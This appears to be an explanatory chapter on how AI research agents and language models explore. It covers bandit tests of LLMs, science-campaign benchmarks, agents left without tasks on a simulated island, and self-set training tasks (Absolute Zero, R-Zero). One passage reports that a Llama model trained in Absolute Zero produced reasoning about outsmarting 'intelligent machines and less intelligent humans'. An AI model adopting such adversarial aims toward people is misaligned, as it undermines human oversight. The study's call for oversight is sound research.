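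The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing experiments by judgement instead of by UCT, because ARTS differs from AIRA in other ways. ARTS's scaled score on the brain-activity task fell from 0.81 to 0.47 without its initial study of the data, and to 0.51 without the random draw of hypotheses. ARTS also used OpenAI's o3 as its scientist. Its rivals normally use one model both to propose ideas and to code them, and Juneja and colleagues gave them the same executor as ARTS, the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. If that model also proposed the rivals' ideas, some of ARTS's lead is due to o3.

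Other results support this explanation. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, as the scientist, ARTS did worse than the evolutionary method MLEvolve on nine of 12 tasks. Changing the executor while keeping o3 as the scientist raised the scaled score on a language-modelling task from 0.20 to 0.72.

Juneja and colleagues also credit the variety of ARTS's ideas. By their count, 45% of its experiments tried a completely new hypothesis, compared with 3% for AIRA and none for MLEvolve. Zou and colleagues, however, found no significant link between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance, and agents that explored in a few consistent directions tended to do better. The two studies measured variety differently, one by labelling hypotheses and the other by comparing code, so they may not really conflict. But variety can also be a disadvantage. In one ARTS run on a maze task,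 the scientist repeatedly identified a network with memory as the obvious next step, and the random draw picked something else every time. (That account is in the paper's appendix. The main text says that ARTS did build such a network and reached a score of 53.0 with it.)

A long search produces more logs than a model can process at once, so Juneja and colleagues also tried training the scientist on its own results during the search. This raised Qwen3-4B's average scaled score on the 12 tasks from 0.72 to 1.01, where 1 is the best human result. The trained model matched or beat o3 on about half of the tasks, at as little as a fifth of the inference cost. The training reward depends only on an experiment's score. It is 1 for a score in the top 30% so far and −0.5 for an experiment that produces no valid score, so the scientist gets a negative reward for a good idea if a coding error makes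 the experiment fail.

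## How well do language models explore by their own judgement?

ARTS's results depend on more than its language model's judgement about what to try. A bandit problem tests that judgement more directly, because the model doesn't have to write code and UCB provides a standard for comparison. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. One button paid out 60% of the time, and the other four each paid out 40% of the time. Before each of 100 presses, the model received a description of the problem and the results so far.

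They built 32 prompts from five choices:

- The options were either buttons or advertisements.
- The prompt either hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation or didn't.
- It gave either a list of all past results or a summary with each button's number of presses and average.
- The model named either one button or a probability for each.
- It either answered at once or reasoned step by step first.

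### The button that GPT-4 stopped pressing

Total reward over 100 presses is so noisy that 10 or 20 runs can't separate good methods from bad ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted suffix failures, runs in which the model never pressed the best button in the second half. Such a run is unlikely to recover, just as the greedy program never went back to catalyst B. GPT-4 did better than the other two models, with these results:

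| Method | Suffix failures | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.47 |
| Greedy choice | 48% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 with hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 0.68 |
| The same, with an extra reminder to reason | 0% | 0.47 |

On this scale, always pressing one of the worse buttons earns 0 on average and always pressing the best one earns 1. The basic prompt lists every result and gives no hint, and the model must answer immediately. Each GPT-4 figure comes from only 10 runs.

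With the basic prompt, GPT-4 earned more than UCB even though half of its runs failed. In some runs it settled on the best button very quickly, and in others it hardly ever pressed that button. When the runs were longer, at 500 presses, more than 60% of them ended in suffix failure and GPT-4 earned substantially less than UCB, so a short test can make a poor explorer look good.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 pressed the button with the best average so far only 52% of the time, so it wasn't simply greedy. When it answered with probabilities, it explored too much and kept dividing its presses fairly equally among the buttons, even in runs of 200 presses.

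Only the last prompt avoided both problems. In 40 further runs of 200 presses each, GPT-4 had one suffix failure with this prompt, compared with five when it got the full list of results instead of the summary. Its median reward with the summary was 0.54, close to Thompson sampling's 0.59 but well below UCB's 0.70. The summary contains the same counts and averages that UCB uses. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that the summary would help much less with many options, because each would have only a few results to average. An agent testing research ideas usually has many options and few results for each.

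### Does a newer model keep exploring?

Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, ran a similar test with Llama-3.1 8B over 500 trials. The gap between the best arm and the others was again 0.2, so an agent that never chose the best arm would have a regret of 100.

| Method | Suffix failures | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1% | 17.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 25.7 |
| Greedy choice | 47% | 48.5 |
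| Llama, temperature 0 | 90% | 90.0 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 85% | 86.9 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 34.6 |
| Llama with DORA | 0% | 28.7 |

At ordinary settings, Llama-3.1 8B did much worse than the greedy rule. It is a small model from 2024, so we can't conclude from this result that the strongest models of 2026 would also fail. A coding agent could avoid the problem by writing a short program that calculates upper confidence bounds.

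Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word or part of a word. Gurjar and colleagues argue that this is the wrong place to add randomness, because two differently worded answers can mean the same action. On the other hand, "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word but lead to different results. DORA therefore randomises over whole actions. It asks the model for several actions at once, since repeated requests for a single action mostly produce the same one. It then gives each action the score

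s = α · (average log-probability) − (1 − α) · (variance of the log-probabilities).

The log-probabilities are those the model assigns to the parts of the action's text. DORA rescales both terms before combining them. The variance term penalises actions with a few very unlikely parts, which are often malformed. DORA picks an action with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is the action's score. If two actions score 0.8 and 0.6, DORA picks the higher-scoring one 50% of the time at λ = 0, 73% at λ = 5 and almost always at λ = 40. In the bandit test, λ rose from 0 to 40 over the run.

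Raising the temperature to 1.5, without DORA, achieved most of the improvement over the ordinary settings. It cut the regret from 86.9 to 34.6, and DORA cut it by a further 6. DORA's schedule also requires knowing the length of the run. DORA's score measures how likely the model is to suggest an action, not how uncertain the model is about the action's value, so it has no equivalent of the UCB bonus that grows while an arm isn't tried.

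In text adventures, DORA lets the model decide at each step whether to explore and how strongly, and discards any action the agent has already tried in the same situation. With Qwen-2.5 7B, DORA scored 45.5% on TextWorld, a cooking game, compared with 31.4% for ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

Gurjar and colleagues report that EVOLvE, a 2025 project by other researchers, taught models to explore by imitating classical bandit algorithms, and that fine-tuning brought the largest gains.

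### Six campaigns with real measurements

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) tests much stronger models on problems closer to the chemist's. It has six campaigns based on published work in biology, chemistry and materials science. General-purpose coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, start with some measured examples and order experiments in batches, using the results of each batch to choose the next. In five campaigns, a simulated laboratory returns the published measurements. In the sixth, on propylene, it returns predictions from a model that the original researchers trained on their data.

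After the last batch, the agent has to submit a program that predicts which untested designs are best. A trial passes only if it gets through two gates. The discovery gate requires the agent to have measured enough good designs. The learning gate tests how well the program ranks designs that the agent could not measure, using

NDCG = (1/Z) · Σ rᵢ / log₂(i + 1).

Here rᵢ is the value of the design that the program ranks in place i, and Z is the sum for a perfect ranking. A design counts half as much in third place as in first. The sum covers the top 20 or 100 places, and the score needed to pass ranges from 0.37 to 0.70.

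Wen and Liu ran ten combinations of agent and model three times on each campaign. Of the 180 trials, 51 passed:

| Campaign | Measurements allowed | Passed | Failed discovery only | Failed learning only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease: a more active enzyme | 384 of 20,000 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Biosensor: a protein that detects lead but not zinc | 30 of 677 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| Propylene: copper alloys for making it from CO₂ | 60 of 736 | 6 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
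| Suzuki: conditions for a coupling reaction | 192 of 2,764 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Oxygen evolution: metal-oxide catalysts | 192 of 3,419 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Coercivity: alloys that resist demagnetisation | 64 of 604 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| All | | 51 | 29 | 34 | 66 |

In 18 trials each, GPT-6 Astra passed 72% and Opus 5.5 passed 67%, a difference of one trial. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 44%, Muse Wonder 39% and GPT-5.6 Luna 28%, while the other five passed 11% or less. Astra's 18 trials cost $190 in total, compared with $7 for Luna's.

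By the second batch, even the trials that eventually failed were choosing good designs at 2.0 to 7.6 times the rate of random selection. But many agents took too long to reach a high enough rate. In the biosensor campaign, an agent needs 21 good variants from 30 measurements, or 70%. Successful trials averaged that rate in the first batch, while the others reached it only in the last. Opus 5.5 ranked unseen variants well enough in all three of its biosensor trials, but found only 16, 19 and 17 good ones.

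Other agents found good designs that were too similar. In one nuclease trial, Sonnet 5.5 found 195 improved enzymes, more than the required 190, but they came from only 142 families of near-identical variants, and the gate required 175 families.

The two gates can also conflict, much as low regret conflicts with identifying the best arm. In the oxygen-evolution campaign, agents could measure catalysts with two or three metals but had to rank ones with four. When Wen and Liu chose the measurements with a greedy rule, the resulting program had a median ranking score of 0.407. Spreading the measurements evenly over the possibilities gave 0.497, still below the 0.55 that the learning gate required. Thirteen trials found enough good catalysts and failed only the learning gate. Their agents may have concentrated too much on promising regions, or simply built poor predictive models.

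### Would UCB have done better?

The agents were free to write their own UCB program. Wen and Liu also tested some standard rules themselves. The comparison is clearest on coercivity, the campaign that the fewest agents passed. The best alloys lie in two separate regions, or peaks, but the agents didn't know how many peaks there were. The published literature and the starting data point to alloys of cobalt and nickel. In nine of the 30 trials, the agent never reached the second peak.

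A UCB rule narrowly passed both gates, and it passed them in all 12 versions of the campaign that Wen and Liu tried. The versions differed only in the order of the list of alloys. Expected improvement, the older rule for choosing trials, scored 0.10 on the discovery gate, which required 0.60.

UCB had considerable help, though. Coercivity changes about five times faster with the amount of iron than with the amount of cobalt, and Wen and Liu gave UCB a predictive model that allowed for this. The agents had to discover for themselves that iron mattered more. When Wen and Liu's reference strategy used a model that treated all directions alike, it found only one of the ten target alloys in the peak it covered less well. The comparison therefore shows that a UCB rule with a suitable model can solve the campaign, but not that the agents failed because they lacked an exploration bonus.

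In the propylene campaign, the agents explored better than the standard method, the original study's Bayesian optimisation procedure. One gate required finding at least seven of the 14 good alloys, and 25 of the 30 agent trials did so. The Bayesian procedure typically found about five, and it passed both this gate and the learning gate in only two of 30 versions of the campaign. Textbook knowledge alone doesn't explain the agents' results, because a textbook ranking of the added metals found only about two good alloys. Most of the 25 agent trials that found enough good alloys then failed the learning gate.

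The models may have seen the published data in training, so memory could have helped the agents in all six campaigns. Wen and Liu blocked known sources of the answers during the trials, but say that only unpublished experiments would fully solve the problem.

### Using the evidence already collected

In other tests, the agent has to identify a hidden mechanism instead of finding good designs. Wen and Liu mention the Active Causal Discovery Benchmark, by Deb, Shah and Krishnan, in which agents have to work out a causal structure with a limited number of interventions. In NewtonBench, the agent has to discover altered laws of physics. For example, it might choose the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, observe the force, and try to work out a law of gravity that differs from the real one.

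In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), Yu, Feng and colleagues studied why agents fail at such tasks by running a ReAct agent with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on NewtonBench and on ActiveSciBench-Chem, where the agent has to find the equation for an enzyme reaction. Besides coding mistakes, they found three main types of error. The agent made claims that its data didn't support, considered too few hypotheses, or kept believing a hypothesis after recognising that the evidence conflicted with it. The most common type was unsupported claims on NewtonBench and considering too few hypotheses on the enzyme task. The third type made up about a quarter of the failures on both.

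Yu and colleagues' remedy, EpiCompass, keeps a written record of what the agent believes and why:

- After each experiment, it checks every hypothesis against all the results so far and marks each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral.
- The model uses these marks to give each hypothesis a probability, and notes conflicts that no hypothesis explains.
- When the agent needs a new hypothesis, the model suggests four and picks one, considering both the evidence for it and whether it opens a new direction.
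- When the agent first submits an answer, it has to review the whole record. It can then confirm the answer, change it or run more experiments if its budget allows.

The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | NewtonBench: ReAct | EpiCompass | Enzyme reactions: ReAct | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 79.0 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7 | 53.0 | 87.7 | 90.1 |
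| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 72.1 | 69.1 | 85.2 |

EpiCompass helped the agents interpret evidence more than it broadened their search. In 243 NewtonBench runs with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the number with unsupported claims fell from 61 to 48, and the number in which the agent kept a belief despite conflicting evidence fell from 38 to 23. The number in which the agent searched too narrowly fell only from 41 to 36.

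But choosing among several hypotheses still seems to matter. When Yu and colleagues removed the belief updates, accuracy on NewtonBench fell from 60.9% to 57.7%. It fell to 54.6% when they also removed the final review, and to 47.8% when they then removed the choice among four hypotheses. Removing that choice had the largest effect, although a different order of removal might have given different results. On the enzyme task, removing it did not change accuracy.

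Better predictions didn't always come with better explanations. In a third benchmark, DiscoverPhysics, the agent must predict how particles move in a simulated world and explain the laws behind the motion. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, EpiCompass reduced the prediction error from 0.121 to 0.012, but its explanations scored 0.506, slightly below ReAct's 0.539.

### Thirty hours on an island without a task

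All these agents had a goal. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied what an agent would do without one. They put 13 copies of Claude Opus 4.7, each running in Claude Code, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. The island had platforms of different heights, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects, and it received text descriptions of its surroundings. Every hour, the program restored the island and cleared the agent's session, but the agent kept its notes.

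The first message was just "Begin", and a program told the agent to continue whenever it stopped. Cloos says in Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026) that the team wanted as few restrictions as possible. But a file called SOUL.md gave the agent some direction by describing it as curious, easily bored, and interested in exploring and learning. Two other files were for recording events and general knowledge.

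The agents climbed hills, built towers, drew pictures with cubes and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They also ran experiments. One agent noticed that a block flew unusually far when thrown during a jump, and guessed that the block inherited the thrower's velocity. It compared throws from the ground and in mid-air with the same settings. It also predicted that a throw while falling would go less far, and a test confirmed this. Six agents discovered the mid-air throw, which the designers hadn't known was possible.

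Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of 13 new copies that had no experience of the island:

- Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the new ones. This required extra cubes, which an agent could make by throwing the rock hard enough.
- The experienced agents moved an average of 10.3 objects to the Spire, the island's highest point, and the new ones moved 3.5.
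- Three experienced agents failed to throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform, compared with more than half of the new ones.
- The two groups did about equally well at building the tallest possible tower.

The model's weights never changed, so the agents' notes must account for the difference. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by editing the notes. One agent's average fell from six towers to two after they deleted every mention of making cubes with the rock, while its other scores didn't change. Without its notes on mid-air throws, another agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a block onto the Spire.

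The agents learned useful things without a task, but the experiment doesn't show that choosing their own activities was better than practising assigned ones, because no group spent 30 hours on assigned practice. It also doesn't show how much the learning depended on the instruction to be curious, because every agent in the comparison had SOUL.md. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a shorter system prompt, but didn't include them in the comparison. The researchers also argue that the behaviour meets several standard criteria for play. In UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, a cognitive scientist from Berkeley says that the models may be playing but that the paper doesn't establish it.

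Some agents reached false conclusions. One concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulator has no aerodynamics and the agent had compared measurements that weren't comparable. Another wrote that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. This agent was one of the weakest tower builders among the experienced agents, and it built significantly taller towers after Cloos and colleagues deleted the belief from its notes.

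Agent 12 never learned to climb. The other 12 agents recorded how to combine jumping and moving to get onto a platform, but Agent 12 spent 25 sessions in a row drawing figures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Before each one, it checked its notes to find a shape it hadn't drawn yet. It never got onto a platform, either during its 30 hours or in the later tests.

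## What happens when a model chooses the tasks it is trained on?

The island agents improved only through their notes, but a program can also choose the training data that change its weights. Each training task is then an experiment, and its value is how much the program learns from it.

*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) divides this choice between two loops. The outer loop collects new data (active collection), and the inner loop decides which of the collected data to train on next (prioritised training). If the chemist were training a program to predict yields, the outer loop would decide which reactions to run, and the inner loop would decide which of the measured reactions to train the program on again.

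Jiang and colleagues argue that most research on exploration concerns only the inner loop. A novelty bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge* makes an agent more likely to visit rooms it has rarely seen, but the agent can still only visit rooms that the game contains.

The outer loop can also get stuck. Their example is a shopping assistant that finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, so its next batch of data contains more Amazon pages, and retraining makes it even better at using Amazon. Eventually it stops visiting other shops, although some may be cheaper. The model is then already the best one for the data it generates, so further retraining changes nothing. The greedy program got stuck on catalyst A in much the same way.

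To avoid this, the outer loop should look for tasks that the agent can't yet do perfectly but can quickly get better at. In simplified form, Jiang and colleagues score a possible task m by

score(m) = C(m) + a · D(m) − b · G(m).

C is how much the current agent could learn from the task. D is the task's distance from the best tasks found so far, which encourages variety. G is the task's distance from a set of example tasks that people care about. The weights are a and b. Without G, the search could find endless learnable puzzles that are no use to anyone. Jiang and colleagues present this as a direction for research and say they don't have a specific solution.

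### Picking the next task by learning progress

To use such a score, a designer has to measure how much the agent learns from a task. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, did this for a fixed list of tasks, treating each as an arm of a bandit. One of their rewards is *prediction gain*, the amount by which training on some examples reduces the network's loss (a measure of its prediction error) on those same examples. They divide the gain by the time the examples take to process, because they want the fastest progress.

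Suppose a network is learning arithmetic, and one training step on each task has these effects:

| Task | Loss before | Loss after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one-digit numbers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| Multiplying ten-digit numbers | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The network has nothing left to learn from the first task, and the third is still too hard. A rule that picked the task with the highest loss would choose multiplication, and the network would make no progress. Prediction gain favours three-digit addition until the network masters it. By then, the network may have learned enough to start improving at a harder task.

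These rewards change as the network learns, so UCB1's guarantee doesn't apply. Graves and colleagues used Exp3.S, a bandit algorithm designed for changing rewards. It keeps a weight wᵢ for each of the N tasks and picks task i with probability

0.95 · e^(wᵢ) / Σ e^(w) + 0.05 / N.

If three-digit addition has a weight of 4 and the other two tasks have weights of 0, the algorithm picks addition 93% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. The second term keeps the algorithm trying multiplication occasionally, so it can detect when the network becomes able to learn multiplication.

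Noise can inflate prediction gain. If the task is to predict coin flips, training on ten flips makes the network better at predicting those ten, although it has learned nothing about the next ten. Graves and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the expected gain is the true progress plus a term that grows with the variability of the examples. Measuring the loss on fresh examples from the same task removes this bias but makes the reward noisier.

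In one test, the network had to copy a sequence a given number of times. The 169 tasks covered sequences of 1 to 13 items and 1 to 13 repeats, and the goal was to master the hardest. Training only on the hardest task failed completely. With the best reward, which was based on the growth in the network's complexity, the network learned the hardest task about twice as fast as it did when tasks were picked at random. The algorithm first concentrated on short sequences with many repeats, then on long sequences with few. But that result came from a form of training that tends to slow learning down. With ordinary training, the network learned only somewhat faster using prediction gain as the reward than it did with random choice, and several other rewards were much worse.

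Graves and colleagues call choosing tasks at random a surprisingly strong benchmark. They suggest that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest also change its weights the most, so learning is partly concentrated on those tasks even when tasks are chosen at random. Researchers still use bandits to order the training of language models, as in *Manifold Bandits* (2026).

### Tasks that the model writes itself

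Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers a question, a program checks the final answer, and training makes correct answers more likely. People usually supply the questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model write the questions as well as answer them, with Python as the judge:

- The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a short program and an input.
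- Python runs the program twice to get the correct output. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give two different outputs.
- The model tries to solve the task several times. It has to predict the output, or find an input that would produce a given output.
- Python checks the answers, and training updates the model based on how well it did at both proposing and solving.

In a third kind of task, the model has to write a program that fits example inputs and outputs. The process began with a single program, which returned its input unchanged.

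If the model solves a task in a fraction p of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0. Hard tasks therefore get the highest reward, as long as the model sometimes solves them.

This reward uses difficulty as an imperfect stand-in for learning. Suppose a program scrambles its input in a way the model can't follow, then returns one of ten digits. The model will guess correctly one time in ten. With ten attempts per task, proposing such programs earns 0.55 on average, however long training lasts, while a learnable task that the model solves half the time earns 0.50. Graves and colleagues' measure on fresh examples would give the scrambling program no reward on average.

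Training on its own tasks raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and maths benchmarks. The best comparable model trained on questions that people had selected scored 48.6. Most of the improvement was in maths, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although its tasks involved only code. Larger models gained more, with an improvement of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

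Learning to choose tasks accounted for only part of this improvement. In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues used the full method to raise the score of the general-purpose version of the 7-billion-parameter model from 39.8 to 46.8. When the model still wrote tasks but was trained only to solve them, it scored 45.4, so training it to propose tasks added 1.4 of the 7.0 points. Showing the model its earlier tasks, so that it could write different ones, mattered more, since the score was 43.8 without them.

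A Llama model trained the same way sometimes produced worrying reasoning. In one case, it wrote that the aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that models still need oversight when they set their own tasks.

### When a vote decides what is correct

Python can check only some kinds of question. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without any outside check. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained them in turn:

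- The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right.
- Training rewards the Challenger for questions on which about half of the answers match the label.
- The improved Challenger writes 8,000 new questions. R-Zero keeps those with three to seven matching answers out of ten.
- Training rewards the Solver for giving the label as its answer. The cycle then starts again.

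If p is the fraction of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, before a penalty for repetition. The two systems therefore favour different levels of difficulty:

| Correct answers (Absolute Zero) or matching answers (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

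The vote can also train the Solver to give wrong answers. If the Solver gives the same wrong answer six times and the right answer four times, training rewards the wrong one. Discarding questions with fewer than three matching answers removes many unreliable labels, but discarding those with more than seven probably removes some of the most reliable ones.

Even so, the Solver improved. Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, rose from an average of 42.6 to 49.9 on seven maths benchmarks. (The paper's abstract gives the gain as 6.5 points, not 7.3.) Training the same model on problems with human-written labels gave an average of about 50.6. With an untrained Challenger, R-Zero reached 45.0, so about two-thirds of the gain came from training the Challenger. With an 8-billion-parameter model, that share was about a third.

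All the models improved at first but eventually got worse. In a test of longer training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.1 after three rounds and 46.5 after a fourth. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, while larger models kept improving for longer.

The labels also became less accurate. Huang and colleagues treated GPT-4o's answers as correct and found that the labels' accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. In a larger check against another model, Gemini, accuracy fell from 71% to 49% and then to 42% in the fourth round.

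Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because when about half of the labels were correct, the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving while the smallest was already getting worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on its own output may also make a model's data less varied and exaggerate the model's biases. The problem was worse when one model played both roles. That model's score peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were correct. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it computes the answers by running Python.

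Researchers have extended self-set tasks to other areas. *LongZero* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning over long texts. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one role proposes a question, another writes code to draw the picture, and a third answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and reports that earlier methods often did poorly on open-domain questions, partly because their data weren't diverse enough. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the other two roles so that the model can also practise tasks whose answers no program can check, but it still relies on predefined pairs of better and worse answers.

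### Rewarding unusual answers

R-Zero penalises repetition to keep its questions varied. It groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. If a quarter of the questions are near-copies, each of them loses 0.25 of reward. Without this penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's maths average fell from 49.1 to 45.8, a drop of about half its improvement over the base model.

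The Solver's answers can lose variety too. Suppose a model uses one correct method in 40% of its attempts at a problem and another in 2%. With eight attempts per training step, the second method doesn't appear in 85% of steps. Training then makes the first method more likely and other methods less likely, so the second may disappear. Losing it does no harm on the original problem, but it might be the only method that works on another.

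An exploration bonus can counteract this. Long solutions almost never repeat word for word, so it's no use counting them, but final answers to a maths problem do recur. A designer could therefore add a UCB-style bonus of

c / √n

to the reward for each answer, where n is the number of times the model has given that answer to that problem. With c = 0.5, a correct answer that the model has given 100 times earns 1.05, while a new wrong answer earns 0.5. With c = 2, the correct answer earns 1.2 and the new wrong answer earns 2.

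The larger bonus could make things worse. UCB1 had only three catalysts to explore, but a maths problem has unlimited wrong answers, so the model could keep earning the full bonus by giving a new one each time. Counting final answers also can't protect a rare method that reaches the same answer as a common one, because the two share a count.

Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that exploration in reasoning language models was still understudied. They suggested that future work could reward exploration or diversity in both proposing and solving tasks.

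### Does this training add new abilities?

A higher score may mean that the model can now solve new problems, or only that it more often finds solutions it could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate these possibilities with *pass@k*, which gives the model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

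Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The average scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 20 | 61% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to somebody who wants one answer, but there are fewer problems that it can ever solve.

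Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when both had one attempt at each problem, but fewer when both had tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at each problem on the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. During one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The base models were also fairly likely to produce the reasoning that the trained models used, which suggests that training had mostly made existing solutions more common.

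With so many attempts, a model might get the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them at least one solution had valid reasoning. The trained model had also answered 25, with valid reasoning for 23. Lucky answers are even less likely in coding, because a program has to pass every test.

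Yue and colleagues contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions. Distilled models could often solve problems that their base models could not, probably because the stronger model's solutions contained methods that the base models lacked.

These models were trained on questions that people chose, so the study doesn't directly test self-set tasks. But the results for Absolute Zero and R-Zero don't show new abilities either. Both papers mostly report scores based on one answer per problem. For its hardest benchmarks, R-Zero reports average accuracy over 32 attempts, which differs from pass@32. These scores could rise just because the model finds familiar solutions more often. R-Zero's vote makes this especially likely, because it never rewards a correct answer that is less common than a wrong one. Absolute Zero can reward a correct answer that appears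 only once.

However, ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model for much longer, reports gains on tasks that its base model never solved. Yue and colleagues had limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time, and suggested that more training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might achieve more. The dispute was still going on in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base* took the opposite position to theirs in its title.

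Whether a problem counts as "never solved" depends on how many times the base model tried it. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will still fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. A convincing test would need new problems that the model can't have memorised, a check that guesses can't pass, and thousands of attempts by the base model. The trained model would have to solve those problems regularly, and still do better than the base model as both got more attempts.

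Even then, people could disagree about what counts as new. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so training that rewards only complete solutions will almost never give a reward. If the model first practises each step separately, it might learn to get each one right 90% of the time. It would then solve the whole problem in 59% of attempts. The base model would have about a 1% chance of solving it even once in 1,024 attempts. By the pass@k test, this is a new ability, although the base model could already do each step some of the time.

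## Which parts of such an agent do its designers fix, and what follows if they are wrong?

A model that sets its own training tasks still relies on people for the training method and the reward. Every agent in the earlier sections starts with parts like these. One of them is the hypothesis class, the set of possible descriptions of the world that the agent can represent and test. Designers supply the following to four of the agents:

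| Agent | Possible actions | Hypothesis class | Measure of success | Simulator or checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | A list of arms | Each arm has a fixed average between 0 and 1 | Reward per trial | None, only real trials |
| GP-UCB | A range of settings | Functions that are smooth in the kernel's sense | The measured value | None, only real measurements |
| AlphaZero | The legal moves | Whatever its neural network can represent | Win, draw or loss | The exact rules of the game |
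| AutoDiscovery | Any test that the language model can code | Any claim that the model can put into words | Change in the model's belief | The user's dataset, Python and the model itself |

An agent could go beyond what its designers gave it in three senses:

- **Finding something unforeseen inside the supplied space.** AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol astonished professional players, but it was on the list of legal moves.
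- **Enlarging the space.** The chemist's program might add a solvent that nobody listed, or start to consider that humidity affects the yield.
- **Changing the measure of success.** The chemist might find that the highest yields come with a toxic by-product, and decide to maximise purity instead.

GP-UCB can do the first of these when it finds a good temperature that nobody expected. It can't do the other two, and it may not even find the best temperature if its hypothesis class is wrong.

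### Error bars that ignore surprises

GP-UCB's designer gives it the range of settings, the kernel and a limit on how complicated the unknown function can be. If the function meets these conditions, with high probability it stays within the program's confidence bounds everywhere. Bogunovic and Krause (2021) point out in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* that the usual bounds are no longer valid for functions that don't meet them.

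If the designers choose the wrong kernel, the program may not detect this, because its uncertainty σ depends on where it has measured but not on what it found. In the earlier example, the standard deviation at 63 degrees was 17.5 percentage points after yields of 40%, 70% and 60% at three other temperatures. It would have been the same if the yields had been 5%, 95% and 5%. Designers often let the program re-estimate the kernel's settings from the data, but it can choose only among the kernels they allowed.

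### A straight line through two points

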